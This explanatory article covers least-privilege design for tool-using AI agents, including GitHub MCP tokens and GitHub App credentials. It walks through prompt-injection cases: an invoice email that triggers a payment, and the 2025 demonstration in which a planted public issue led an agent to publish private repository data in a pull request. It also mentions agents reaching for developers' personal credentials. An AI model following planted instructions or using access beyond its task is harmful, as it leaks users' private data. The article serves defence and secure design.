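# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents: limiting what they can reach and authorising each action

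## How an AI agent gets its permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a program that reads files, or an interface for posting comments on a website. Most of them restrict access, so somebody has to give the agent a credential, a secret such as a token or key that a service accepts as proof of authority. Each credential has a scope, the set of resources and operations it covers.

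Least privilege is the principle that a program or person should get only the access their task requires. The principle is about fifty years old in computer security, but agents make it harder to follow. An agent is useful because it can improvise, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. An agent also chooses its next step based on the text it has read so far, some of which strangers may have written.

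### One tool call from start to finish

Take a maintainer of a software project who asks an agent to label the new issues in one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. (A repository holds a project's code and discussions; an issue is a bug report or request that someone has posted there.) Each tool call goes through the same steps:

1. The application that runs the agent sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the tools on offer. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects.
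2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in the inputs: here a repository, an issue number and a label. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The application reads the call and runs the code behind the tool.
4. That code attaches a credential and sends the request to GitHub. The model has no need to see the credential, and in a careful design it never does.
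5. GitHub checks the credential, works out whether it covers this operation on this repository, and adds the label or refuses.
6. The answer goes back to the application, which adds it to the model's context (the text the model works from). The model then proposes another call or stops.

The agent has to read an issue before it can label it, so it goes through this loop more than once. Reading is a tool call, just as writing is. It also carries risk, because it brings new text into the context, and that text can steer every later call.

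Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the AI application as a client that connects to MCP servers. A server offers tools, which the model can choose to call, and resources, read-only data such as files that the application supplies as background. This adds a hop between steps 3 and 5, because the application calls the MCP server, which then calls GitHub. The protocol's first design had no authentication, but its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets a user grant one application limited access to another service. South noted in late 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardised how a server authenticates to the service behind it, and that developers often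 wrote custom code for this. The credential in step 4 may therefore be the user's, the server's or something else, depending on who wrote the server.

### Who is calling, and whether the action is allowed

In step 5, GitHub checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may perform the requested action (authorisation). A token can pass the first check and fail the second, for example when GitHub recognises the agent but the agent's token covers a different repository.

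A call can also pass both checks without being something the user asked for, because scopes are coarser than tasks. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an OAuth scope for reading files, which does not record which documents the task concerns, who may receive the contents, or when the task is over. The service therefore authorises the call without checking whether it fits the task.

When the model chooses a tool, it only proposes a call, and other software has to decide whether to allow it. The tool list in step 1 can't replace that decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that such a list shows what the agent can invoke but not what it is allowed to do. The paper's example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs permission to read the records, but that doesn't include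 permission to send them anywhere. If it processes them on a hosted service, it discloses them to another company, which requires a separate permission. Asking a second agent to review the draft is a further disclosure, and the final delivery has to match the content, recipient and approval that the user had in mind.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of both principles and lists eight rules for designing protection mechanisms. Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, and they hardly considered deliberate attack. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit.

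Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

A third rule from the same list, fail-safe defaults, also matters for agents. It has the system refuse access unless a permission grants it. A mistake in a list of permitted things tends to cause a refusal that somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets an access through, possibly without anyone noticing.

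Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight design principles as warnings, and agent designs often conflict with them. Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, and that two plans for the same goal can need quite different permissions. South goes further, calling advance authorisation of flexible agents "at odds with least privilege". Complete mediation, which requires checking every access, is difficult for a different reason. One call can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call covers none of them.

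Standing access stays valid between tasks, so it relies on an earlier decision to grant permission. An agent given a token for one task can still use it after that task ends. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends issuing short-lived credentials for one task at a time. Someone still has to decide how much each credential should cover.

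### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Narrow access would matter even if agents only made honest mistakes, but *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives a stronger reason for it. Hardy recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates code) in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

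The compiler had no reason to write to that file, and the user had no right to access it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. His colleagues first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but they soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and grant the right to use it. The user would then have to supply a reference to the output file, because its name alone would not grant access.

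A confused deputy, then, is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it for them.

Prompt injection can make an agent use its user's credentials to carry out a stranger's instructions. It happens when the model follows text in material it reads as if the user had written it. Surapani and colleagues trace the indirect form to work by Greshake and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, email or document that a model will later process, without using the application. This works because the user's request and the fetched document arrive as text in the same context, and nothing there enforces a boundary between them. The resulting tool call doesn't show whether the user or the attacker prompted it.

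Surapani and colleagues work through a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the fact that the user's task was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service has authenticated the caller correctly, but it cannot detect that the payment request came from an email.

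Hardy's compiler behaved the same way every time, but a model may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth, and the attacker can keep trying. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank their user's instructions above other text makes injections succeed less often, but a success rate of a few per cent is still high when the action is a payment. They conclude that an injection's severity depends on the authority the agent can use at that moment, not on how clever the text is. That seems right, and it is the main argument for working on permissions as well as on the model.

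Limiting permissions can't prevent every leak. An agent whose job includes both reading confidential files and sending email can leak the files with two calls that are each allowed, and it needs both permissions to do its job.

### Where access can be cut

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can apply least privilege to an agent.

The bluntest way to limit an agent is to remove tools from its inventory, the list of tools the model can call. The remaining tools keep all their power, so a short list can still be dangerous. Another control is to decide whether the current step needs a particular call. Either a person answers an approval prompt, or a policy check is used, in which software outside the model applies written rules and allows the call, refuses it or refers it to someone. South expects users to face thousands of approval requests as agents multiply,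 and to start approving them by reflex.

Finer-grained limits apply to a tool's arguments. An email tool might accept only internal addresses, or a payment tool only amounts below a ceiling. Limits on data restrict how much of a tool's result reaches the model, for instance by blanking out sensitive fields. The model can't leak data it never received, and shorter results leave less room for instructions planted by a stranger.

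The last level is delegation, which determines the permissions a sub-agent inherits when an agent passes on part of its task. An agent that only has to summarise a document should not receive the right to edit it. The Coalition for Secure AI paper recommends narrowing permissions at each handover and rules out granting more than the delegating party had. If someone withdraws the original grant, all permissions derived from it should lapse too.

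A permission check's effectiveness also depends on where it runs. A check close to the model can use the task and the preceding steps as context, but it misses calls that reach the tool by another route. A check at the service is hard to bypass, but the service often receives only a valid credential, without that context. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a persistent trade-off and recommend checks in several places.

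### Whose identity the agent uses

All of these limits apply to a credential that belongs to somebody, and there are three common arrangements.

An agent can act as the user by holding the user's own token, in which case the service cannot tell the two apart. This takes the least work to set up, but it gives the agent access to everything the user can reach, including projects unrelated to the task. The logs also attribute the agent's actions to the user, who may not know about them. Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, a vendor in this market, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent should not automatically get all of a user's privileges, even when the user holds them properly, because agents find unanticipated ways to reach a goal.

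The agent can instead have its own identity. Microsoft describes this arrangement for agents that run in the background, such as ones that monitor network logs. An administrator can limit the agent's access from the start, and its actions appear in the logs under its own identity. But if many people share an agent that has wide access, someone who lacks that access can ask the agent for the data. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it doesn't require prompt injection.

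The third arrangement combines the two. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes how a user can delegate some rights to an agent that keeps a separate identity, using a token that identifies both the user and the agent. In Microsoft's version, a service exchanges the user's token for one that carries the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions, so the agent can reach only what the user may access and has consented to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent research has converged on this kind of delegation.

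Practice appears to lag well behind. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This is one industry survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A token that names both the user and the agent does not by itself protect against prompt injection. An agent following an injected instruction can still use any access the user delegated, although the log will accurately record who the agent was working for.

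Any of the three can be long-lived or short-lived. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats identities created for a single task or session as a separate option. It also notes that people still disagree about whether to attribute an action to the operator, the agent or the task.

### The labelling agent, level by level

Suppose the maintainer now wants the labelling done automatically whenever someone opens an issue. No user is present for the agent to represent, so it is best to give the agent its own identity. GitHub Apps, which are integrations that an owner installs on chosen repositories, provide one. The credential should cover issues in this repository and expire soon after the run.

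| Level | What the agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Read an issue, list the existing labels, add a label | Reading code, searching, commenting, closing issues |
| Calls allowed | One read of the new issue, one read of the label list, a few label additions | Any call after it has labelled the issue |
| Arguments | This repository, the number of the issue that started the run, a label from the existing list | Other repositories, older issues, invented labels |
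| Data returned | The issue's title and text, the label names | Other people's issues, details of the reporter's account |
| Sub-agents | None | Passing on its credential |

The service may not offer permissions that narrow. If the credential that allows labelling also allows commenting and closing, the software between the agent and GitHub has to block calls that comment or close, but anyone who steals the credential can still make those calls directly to GitHub.

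Any stranger can open an issue on a public repository, so this agent will read untrusted text every time it runs. Suppose an issue tells it to copy a file from a private repository into a comment. The model might try to comply, but it would fail because it has no tool for reading the file, its credential does not cover the private repository, and it cannot comment. The stranger can still get the wrong label put on an issue. That is close to harmless unless the label triggers other automation, so any label that does should come off the permitted list. If the same agent ran with the maintainer's own token and a full set of tools, the same issue could lead it to access any repository the maintainer can open.

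## The 2025 GitHub MCP leak: one token for every repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in May 2025 by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the Zurich security company. They connected an agent to a GitHub account with public and private repositories, planted an issue in a public one, and got the agent to publish private information. They used demo repositories and did not attack a third party.

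### The token behind the server

The agent reached GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, an open-source program that users ran on their own computers. GitHub (2025) had released it in April and gave "Show me my private repos" as an example of what users could ask. In the setup instructions for a June release, GitHub (2025) told users to create a personal access token and "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". Whoever installed the server therefore decided the token's scope.

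A GitHub personal access token, which can be classic or fine-grained, lets software act as a particular user. A classic token's scopes mostly describe types of operation. The `repo` scope allows reading and writing in every repository where the user can do so, including private ones. A narrower scope excludes private repositories but still covers all the public ones. With a fine-grained token, the user chooses the repositories and sets separate permissions for issues, file contents, pull requests and other resources. Invariant Labs did not specify which kind it used, but the token covered the private repositories as well as the public one.

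### From a public issue to a public pull request

The public repository, `pacman`, held a simple version of the arcade game, while the private ones held personal projects and sensitive details about the account's supposed owner. The researchers posted an issue on `pacman` that looked like a suggestion for giving the author more recognition. It asked for information about the author and a list of their other repositories to be added to the project's README (the introductory file that visitors see first).

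The rest took one request from the user:

1. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues in `pacman`.
2. The agent fetched the issues through the MCP server and came to the planted one.
3. It followed the instructions there and read data from the private repositories.
4. It put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to a repository's files, and opened that pull request on `pacman`.

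The pull request contained the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary. Nobody had to accept the change to the README for the data to leak, because anyone can see a pull request on a public repository, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent at step 3. But Invariant Labs wrote that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions, though it gave no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that a confirmation prompt only protects people who check the details of every action.

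### Why the researchers did not call it a server bug

Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" but wrote that the server's code was not at fault. GitHub received a valid token from a user entitled to read the private repositories and open a pull request on `pacman`, so each call was legitimate when checked alone. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the agent used the owner's authority on behalf of a stranger.

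The researchers called the problem architectural and concluded that GitHub could not fix it with server-side patches alone. They also claimed that it affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. The demonstration they reported used one model in one client, so their claim about other agents rests on reasoning about the design. That reasoning seems sound, although models presumably differ in how often they follow the instructions in such an issue. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a write-up from the maker of a tool that logs agents' actions, lists no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) for the case and reports finding no response from GitHub.

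GitHub bears some responsibility for this design problem because it made some of the design choices. According to the June instructions, every group of tools was on by default, so an agent that only had to read issues could also create repositories and merge pull requests.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, calls the combination that made the leak possible the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker needs all three: untrusted content to reach the model, private data to steal, and external communication to get the data out.

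Willison had expected people to create this combination by connecting several MCP servers, one with private data and another that exposed the agent to strangers' text. Soon after the demonstration, he noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone had all three elements. Public issues exposed the agent to untrusted text, the token gave it access to private repositories, and pull requests gave it a way to send data out.

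The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' text and can write to a repository may do damage there without seeing anything private. The trifecta also applies to the agent as a whole, so removing one server's ability to send data out achieves little if the user has also connected an email tool. Willison considers the possible ways to send data out almost limitless, since even a link that the user clicks can carry data to an attacker.

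This suggests removing the agent's access to private repositories in the GitHub case, since the task didn't need it. Outlets are hard to list completely, and a maintainer who wants help with public issues needs the agent to read what strangers write.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, but it thought token permissions were often too rigid, so it proposed a policy check that restricts an agent to one repository per session. The company's Guardrails product compares each call with the earlier ones in the session and reports a violation if two repository operations name different repositories or owners. In the demonstration, the agent starts with the `pacman` repository, so the rule would catch its first attempt to read a file from another one. The user doesn't have to choose a repository in advance and can work on a different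 one in the next session.

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of guardrail products because vendors tend to advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. His objection applies more strongly to software that tries to recognise malicious text than to this rule, which compares names and gives the same result however the attacker words the issue.

The rule doesn't cover tools that don't take a repository name. In the June 2025 release, for example, the code search tool takes only a query, so a single call could return private code without naming a second repository. A complete policy would have to block or filter such tools separately. The rule also prevents legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a library and the application that depends on it.

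Enforcing this rule also requires a record of the earlier calls. GitHub (2026) announced that MCP would drop its protocol sessions on 28 July 2026. This change makes servers easier to scale, but they can no longer rely on a protocol session to apply the rule. A client that keeps the conversation can still enforce it, and so can a proxy if it has another way to tell which calls belong together.

### The same issue with a narrower token

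The table compares the token the user gave the server with two fine-grained tokens for `pacman` only. One of these can read and write issues, files and pull requests, and the other can only read issues. Invariant Labs did not test either fine-grained token, but the outcomes follow from how GitHub checks tokens.

| Agent's step | Token for all repositories | `pacman` only, read and write | `pacman` only, read issues |
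|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted issue | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read files in a private repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Write a file on a new branch of `pacman` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Open a pull request on `pacman` | Allowed, with private data in it | Allowed, with nothing from the private repositories | Refused |

Either narrow token stops the leak at the second step, even if the model follows the planted instructions and the user has clicked "Always Allow". GitHub itself refuses the request, so the block also applies to calls that bypass the MCP server.

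An attacker could still use the read-and-write token to do damage inside `pacman`. They could get the agent to close genuine bug reports, rewrite files or open nonsense pull requests under the owner's name. In what is probably the worst case, a stranger could submit a pull request containing malicious code and then use an issue to get the agent to merge it, since the server offers a merge tool. Anyone who later downloaded the project would get that code, and for a popular project this could do more harm than the original leak. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the main branch would prevent this.

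A public repository can also have private data attached to it. The June release included tools for reading secret-scanning alerts, which report credentials committed by mistake, and code-scanning alerts, which report possible security flaws. GitHub normally shows these only to people with elevated access to the repository. If the token covered these alerts, the agent could copy one into a public comment. That would complete the trifecta inside a single repository, so the one-repository rule would not catch it either.

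The token that can only read issues is enough for the user's request. An attacker could still distort the agent's summary of the issues, but the agent couldn't change anything on GitHub.

Narrow tokens take work to maintain. The local server reads one token from its configuration, so a developer who moves between projects has to either swap tokens or create one that covers them all, which is much easier. Each token also acts as the user, and somebody has to renew it by hand, which GitHub App installation tokens avoid.

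### What GitHub changed in the server

GitHub has added many controls to the server, some of them before the demonstration. In April 2025, users could already choose toolsets, or groups of related tools. SamMorrowDrums (2025), one of the project's developers, says in the discussion *Feedback for dynamic tool selection* that toolsets were offered because too many tools confused models, and the discussion doesn't mention security.

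Switching off toolsets would have partly protected the demonstration's victim. An agent with only the issues toolset can't read files or open pull requests, so this leak would have failed. With a broad token, though, the agent could still read issues in a private repository and quote them in a comment on a public one.

In October GitHub (2025) reduced the default configuration to the most-used toolsets, mainly to reduce the server's footprint. Later that month GitHub (2025) listed them as context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users. These toolsets include everything the demonstration needed, and GitHub (2026) gave the same defaults in its June 2026 instructions.

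Since December 2025, users of the hosted server have also been able to select individual tools. The June 2026 instructions give an example for the local version with three tools: one reads files, one reads issues and one creates pull requests. With a token for every repository, an agent limited to these tools still has all three parts of the trifecta. It couldn't write a new file, but it could put private data in the description of a pull request if the repository already had a branch with changes to propose.

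The June 2025 instructions describe a read-only mode that offers the model no tools for changing anything. It would have stopped the pull request, but the agent could still have read the private repositories and leaked their contents through any other connected tool that can send data. The mode also works only if the server enforces it correctly, whereas a token without write permission doesn't depend on the server. A user of version 0.31.0 reported that the setting had no effect when the server ran over HTTP, and that the agent could still create branches and merge pull requests.

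In August 2025 GitHub's hosted server began scanning the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and blocking those that contained recognisable secrets, such as access keys. This would have stopped the agent from pasting a key into the pull request, unless somebody bypassed the block, which GitHub allows in some cases. It would not have stopped the agent from publishing the salary and the relocation plan, and GitHub warned that the feature would not prevent leaks of data other than secrets. The same release added tools for gists, which are snippets people can share without a repository, so the agent gained another place to publish.

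In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. The filter would not have caught the planted issue, because its text was visible.

The same update introduced lockdown mode, which users have to switch on. In public repositories, it hides content written by anyone without push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. This could have prevented the attack, because the model would never have seen the stranger's text. The announcement names the tools for reading a single issue and its comments but doesn't mention the tool that lists issues, which an agent would naturally use for a request like this. GitHub elsewhere describes the mode as covering issues in general, so later versions may cover that tool too.

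Lockdown mode discards many useful contributions to public projects, since most people who report bugs don't have push access. Soon after the demonstration, DevClass called a similar filter proposed for the server "interesting but crude" for the same reason. Lockdown mode suits an agent that works on the maintainers' own plans much better than one that sorts incoming bug reports.

**Limits on the credential.** When GitHub (2025) opened the hosted server to the public in June, it recommended signing in with OAuth to avoid overprivileged tokens, though it still accepted personal access tokens. By September GitHub (2025) was also advertising short-lived credentials. These limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but expiry would not have stopped the agent in the demonstration, which was using its own token during a normal session. In January 2026 GitHub (2026) added a feature that hides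 tools a classic token's scopes don't cover. The `repo` scope covers all the tools involved in the leak, so they would have stayed visible to an agent whose token had that scope.

The June 2026 instructions advise users to create separate tokens for different projects, which is the right advice for this attack. But under minimum scopes they list `repo`, the classic scope that covers every repository the user can access. GitHub has gone further in Agentic Workflows, a separate product that runs agents on repositories and had a similar leak in 2026. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that names the repositories an agent may access. The setting can only narrow what the underlying token allows.

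## GitHub Apps: access limited to chosen repositories

A GitHub App has its own identity, whereas a personal access token acts as a user. The App starts with no permissions. Its developer decides which operations it may perform, and the owner of each account that installs it decides which repositories it may access. Whenever the software that runs the App requests a credential, it can ask for less access than the App has been granted. GitHub enforces all of these limits.

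### From registration to a one-hour token

The maintainer whose agent labels new issues can register an App for it through a form in their account settings. They enter a unique name, which GitHub shows whenever the App does something, and choose whether any account can install the App or only the one registering it. For an in-house agent, limiting installation to the registering account is safer.

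The maintainer then chooses no access, read-only, or read and write for each type of resource, such as Issues, Pull requests or Contents (the repository's files and history). The labelling agent needs read and write access to Issues. A developer who isn't sure what an agent needs can start with few permissions and add more as calls fail. GitHub rejects a call that lacks a permission with a 403 error and lists the permissions the call requires in a response header. If the developer adds a permission later, GitHub asks the owner of each account with an installation to approve it. Until an owner approves, the App keeps its old permissions on that account.

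The maintainer also generates a private key, a secret file for signing requests. GitHub stores only the public part of the key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one.

Next, the account owner installs the App on all repositories or only on selected ones. Choosing all repositories also gives the App access to any created later. A selected list changes only when the owner edits it, except that GitHub automatically gives the App access to any repository the App creates. The owner can also suspend or uninstall the App.

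The App now has permissions but no credential to use them with. Getting one takes two steps:

1. The software that runs the App writes a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement containing the App's ID, the current time and an expiry time. It signs the JWT with the private key. GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* allows a lifetime of at most ten minutes.
2. The software sends the JWT to GitHub and names one installation. GitHub verifies the signature and returns an installation token, which GitHub sets to expire after one hour.

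The agent needs only the installation token to make its calls. It shouldn't have the JWT or the key, because both are more powerful than the token. Someone who copied the JWT would have up to ten minutes to request tokens for any of the App's installations, and each token would work for an hour.

### Asking for less than the installation holds

The request in step 2 can name the repositories and permissions that the token should cover. For the labelling agent on a repository called `web-shop`, it could look like this:

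```
POST /app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens
Authorization: Bearer SIGNED_JWT
Accept: application/vnd.github+json

{
  "repositories": ["web-shop"],
  "permissions": { "issues": "write" }
}
```

Even if the owner has installed the App on twenty repositories and granted it the Contents permission, this token gives the agent write access only to issues in `web-shop`. A request can list up to 500 repositories, but it can't add a repository or permission that the installation lacks. GitHub's reply includes the token's expiry time and permissions, so the software can check them before giving the token to the agent.

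If the request leaves out both lists, as the simplest code does, the token covers everything in the installation. *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub*, a developer's guide by emlautarom1, includes a script that agents run to get a token. The script accepts a repository name after the owner's name but ignores it and requests a token for the owner's whole installation.

Software can revoke a token as soon as a task ends, but GitHub advises developers to cache tokens and reuse them until they expire, which saves requests. For agents, reusing a token is reasonable only within one task. A token cached from a task that edits code could give the next task most of an hour of unneeded write access, when that task might only need to read issues.

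Even this token allows more than the agent needs, because write access to Issues also covers commenting, editing and closing. Restricting the agent to labels therefore still requires a policy check.

### Two hundred repositories and three permissions

If an organisation has 200 repositories and its coding agent uses an App that can read and write Contents, Issues and Pull requests, installing the App on every repository gives it 200 × 3 = 600 combinations of repository and permission. Installing it on one repository reduces that to 3. If the token for that repository is also limited to read-only, the agent can still read Contents, Issues and Pull requests there but can't write to any of them.

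| Where the App is installed | What the token request narrows | Pairs the agent can read | Pairs the agent can change | Pairs a thief with the private key can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 repositories | Nothing | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| All 200 repositories | Down to one repository | 3 | 3 | 600 |
| One repository | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One repository | Down to read-only | 3 | 0 | 3 |

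An agent can do exactly as much whether its token or the installation limits it to one repository. The two limits differ when something goes wrong outside the agent, for example if someone steals the key or a bug drops the repository list from the request. A narrow installation protects against both. A broad installation with narrow tokens is more convenient, because nobody has to ask an owner to add a repository for each new task, but it depends on the software that holds the key.

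The count treats all pairs as equally important, which they aren't. Write access to a payment system's code probably matters more than access to the issues in the other 199 repositories. The count also leaves out what any account can do in public repositories, which is an important gap.

### Acting as the App or for a user

An installation token's permissions depend only on the App. If a user authorises the App to act for them, the App can also obtain a user access token, which allows only what both the App and the user may do. In GitHub's example, the App has access to repositories A and B and the user has access to B and C, so the user access token works only on B. If the App may write there but the user may only read, the token can only read.

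GitHub tells developers to use a user access token whenever an App acts on behalf of a user. Otherwise, the App might let that user see or do things they aren't allowed to. This is the confused deputy problem, and it is a risk with any shared agent that has wide access. Suppose a contractor asks such an agent to summarise a private repository that the contractor can't open. GitHub returns the files if the agent uses an installation token, but refuses if it uses the contractor's user access token. The labelling agent doesn't act on behalf of a user, so it uses an installation token.

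User access tokens last longer, expiring after eight hours by default, and come with a refresh token that can renew them for six months. A developer can restrict a token to a single repository by giving the repository's ID, but GitHub ignores that setting if the App or the user can't access the repository. A mistyped ID would therefore seem to produce a broader token than intended instead of an error, contrary to the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

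Both kinds of token leave a clearer record than a personal access token does. GitHub attributes activity under an installation token to the App, and activity under a user access token to both the user and the App. In emlautarom1's setup, the agent's issues and comments appear under a name ending in `[bot]`.

Commits are harder to attribute, because Git takes the author's name from settings on the machine that makes the commit. emlautarom1 sets the bot's name there as an optional step, but somebody could enter another name. The account that pushed the commit is better evidence of who made it. Agents that share an App are also harder to tell apart, because they all act under one name. An account can register up to 100 Apps, which is enough to give each type of agent its own.

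### How coding agents use the tokens

Vibe Code Web, a coding agent that runs in a cloud sandbox (an isolated computing environment), acts mainly on the user's behalf. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, it uses a user access token to clone repositories, push changes and open pull requests, and the user appears as the author of each pull request. Mistral reserves installation tokens for actions under the GitHub App's own identity. When installing the App, the account owner chooses which repositories it can access.

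Ellipsis, another company that runs agents in cloud sandboxes, gives its customers more control over permissions. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes a new installation token for each session, which covers only the repositories in that session's sandbox. By default the token has all the installation's permissions on those repositories, but customers can narrow it for each agent in a configuration file. For example, an agent that keeps pull request descriptions up to date has only read access to Contents and write access to Pull requests, so GitHub refuses any attempt to push code from its sandbox. The file is kept in the customer's repository, so colleagues can review changes to an agent's permissions as they would review code.

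A narrow token doesn't limit access to data that the agent already has. In another of Ellipsis' examples, the token's repository list lets a documentation agent push only to the documentation repository. The agent can also read the code of a second repository, because both were copied into the sandbox with a separate credential before the agent started.

Customers have less say over permissions with Claude Code's integration. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a packaged step that runs Claude Code inside GitHub's build system and relies on read and write access to Contents, Issues and Pull requests. But all of Anthropic's GitHub features share one App, and installing it grants thirteen permissions, eight with write access. Those eight include Workflows, which covers the files that define build jobs, and Repository hooks. GitHub doesn't let customers accept only some of the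 permissions an App requests. An organisation that wants to grant only the three this integration uses can register its own App for it, but Anthropic's automatic code review still requires the official App.

OpenAI's GitHub app in ChatGPT can only read repositories, while Codex, its coding agent, can push code. Organisation owners use GitHub's settings to choose which repositories are accessible. Chico State, a California university, tells its developers that Codex works with short-lived installation tokens.

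### Who holds the private key

An installation token expires after an hour, but the private key works until somebody deletes it. GitHub warns that the key grants access to every account where the App is installed, which for a vendor's App means every customer's account. A customer can't reduce this risk by asking for narrow tokens, but can reduce it by installing the App on only a few repositories, because the key gives no access to repositories outside the installation.

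GitHub recommends storing the key in a key vault, a service that keeps secrets, and making the key sign-only. The App's software then sends each JWT to the vault and gets back a signature, without holding the key itself. An intruder who takes over that software can still request signatures, but can't copy the key for later use. Wilcox (2026) writes that most people gloss over this advice. Many tutorials and code samples load the key directly into the program, so it ends up in a server's memory, on a developer's laptop or in a build system's store of secrets.

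emlautarom1's guide keeps the key on the developer's own machine, in a file that the token script reads. The guide recommends restricting access to the file, but the agent runs the script itself, so unless something isolates the agent, it can probably read the key too. In that case the one-hour expiry gives little protection, since the agent can make itself a new token at any time. emlautarom1 also warns that an agent may try to use the developer's personal credentials if it finds them on the machine, and suggests a sandbox.

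Registering your own App doesn't necessarily keep its private key in-house either. OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* tells the customer to create an App and upload its private key to ChatGPT. The customer controls the App's permissions and which repositories it can access, but OpenAI also has the key. If a key leaks, the owner has to generate a new one, switch the software to it and delete the old one.

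### What write access to Contents still allows

Most coding agents need the Contents permission, which is broad. *GitHub App permissions details*, from Typo, a vendor of tools for software teams, lists commits, branches, releases and merges among the things the permission covers. It applies to the whole repository, so a token can't give an agent write access to its own working branch but not to the main branch, from which the project usually builds its software.

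Branch protection is a set of rules that a repository's owner places on a branch. The rules can require every change to go through a pull request, with a reviewer's approval and passing tests. Mistral states that Vibe can't bypass these rules, and Chico State tells its developers the same about Codex. The rules work as a second limit, because GitHub applies them even if the token allows the write. But the owner has to set them up, and can remove this second limit for an agent by exempting its account.

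If a repository requires pull requests to be approved, the type of token an agent uses affects who can approve its changes. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If an agent opens one with a user access token, the user counts as its author, so a colleague has to approve it. If the agent uses an installation token, the App is the author, and the person who asked for the change may be able to approve it alone. A team that wants two people to look at every change should then require a second approval.

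Branch protection also doesn't restrict everything the Contents permission allows. The agent can still create and change unprotected branches and publish releases, which are packaged versions of the software that people download. A malicious release could reach a project's users without any change to the main branch.

### From a push to running code

Many repositories use GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, to run tests whenever someone pushes code. The instructions for each job are in workflow files, and an app needs a separate Workflows permission to change them. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions* explains that the company's product, which merges pull requests, may fail without that permission when a pull request changes a workflow file.

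Withholding the Workflows permission is worthwhile, but it doesn't keep the agent's code out of the build system. A typical job installs the project and runs its tests, and an agent with write access to Contents can change what both steps execute by editing ordinary project files. Haulos points out in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that such jobs often have unrestricted network access and the repository's secrets. An agent in a tightly restricted sandbox can therefore get code to run in a much less restricted environment.

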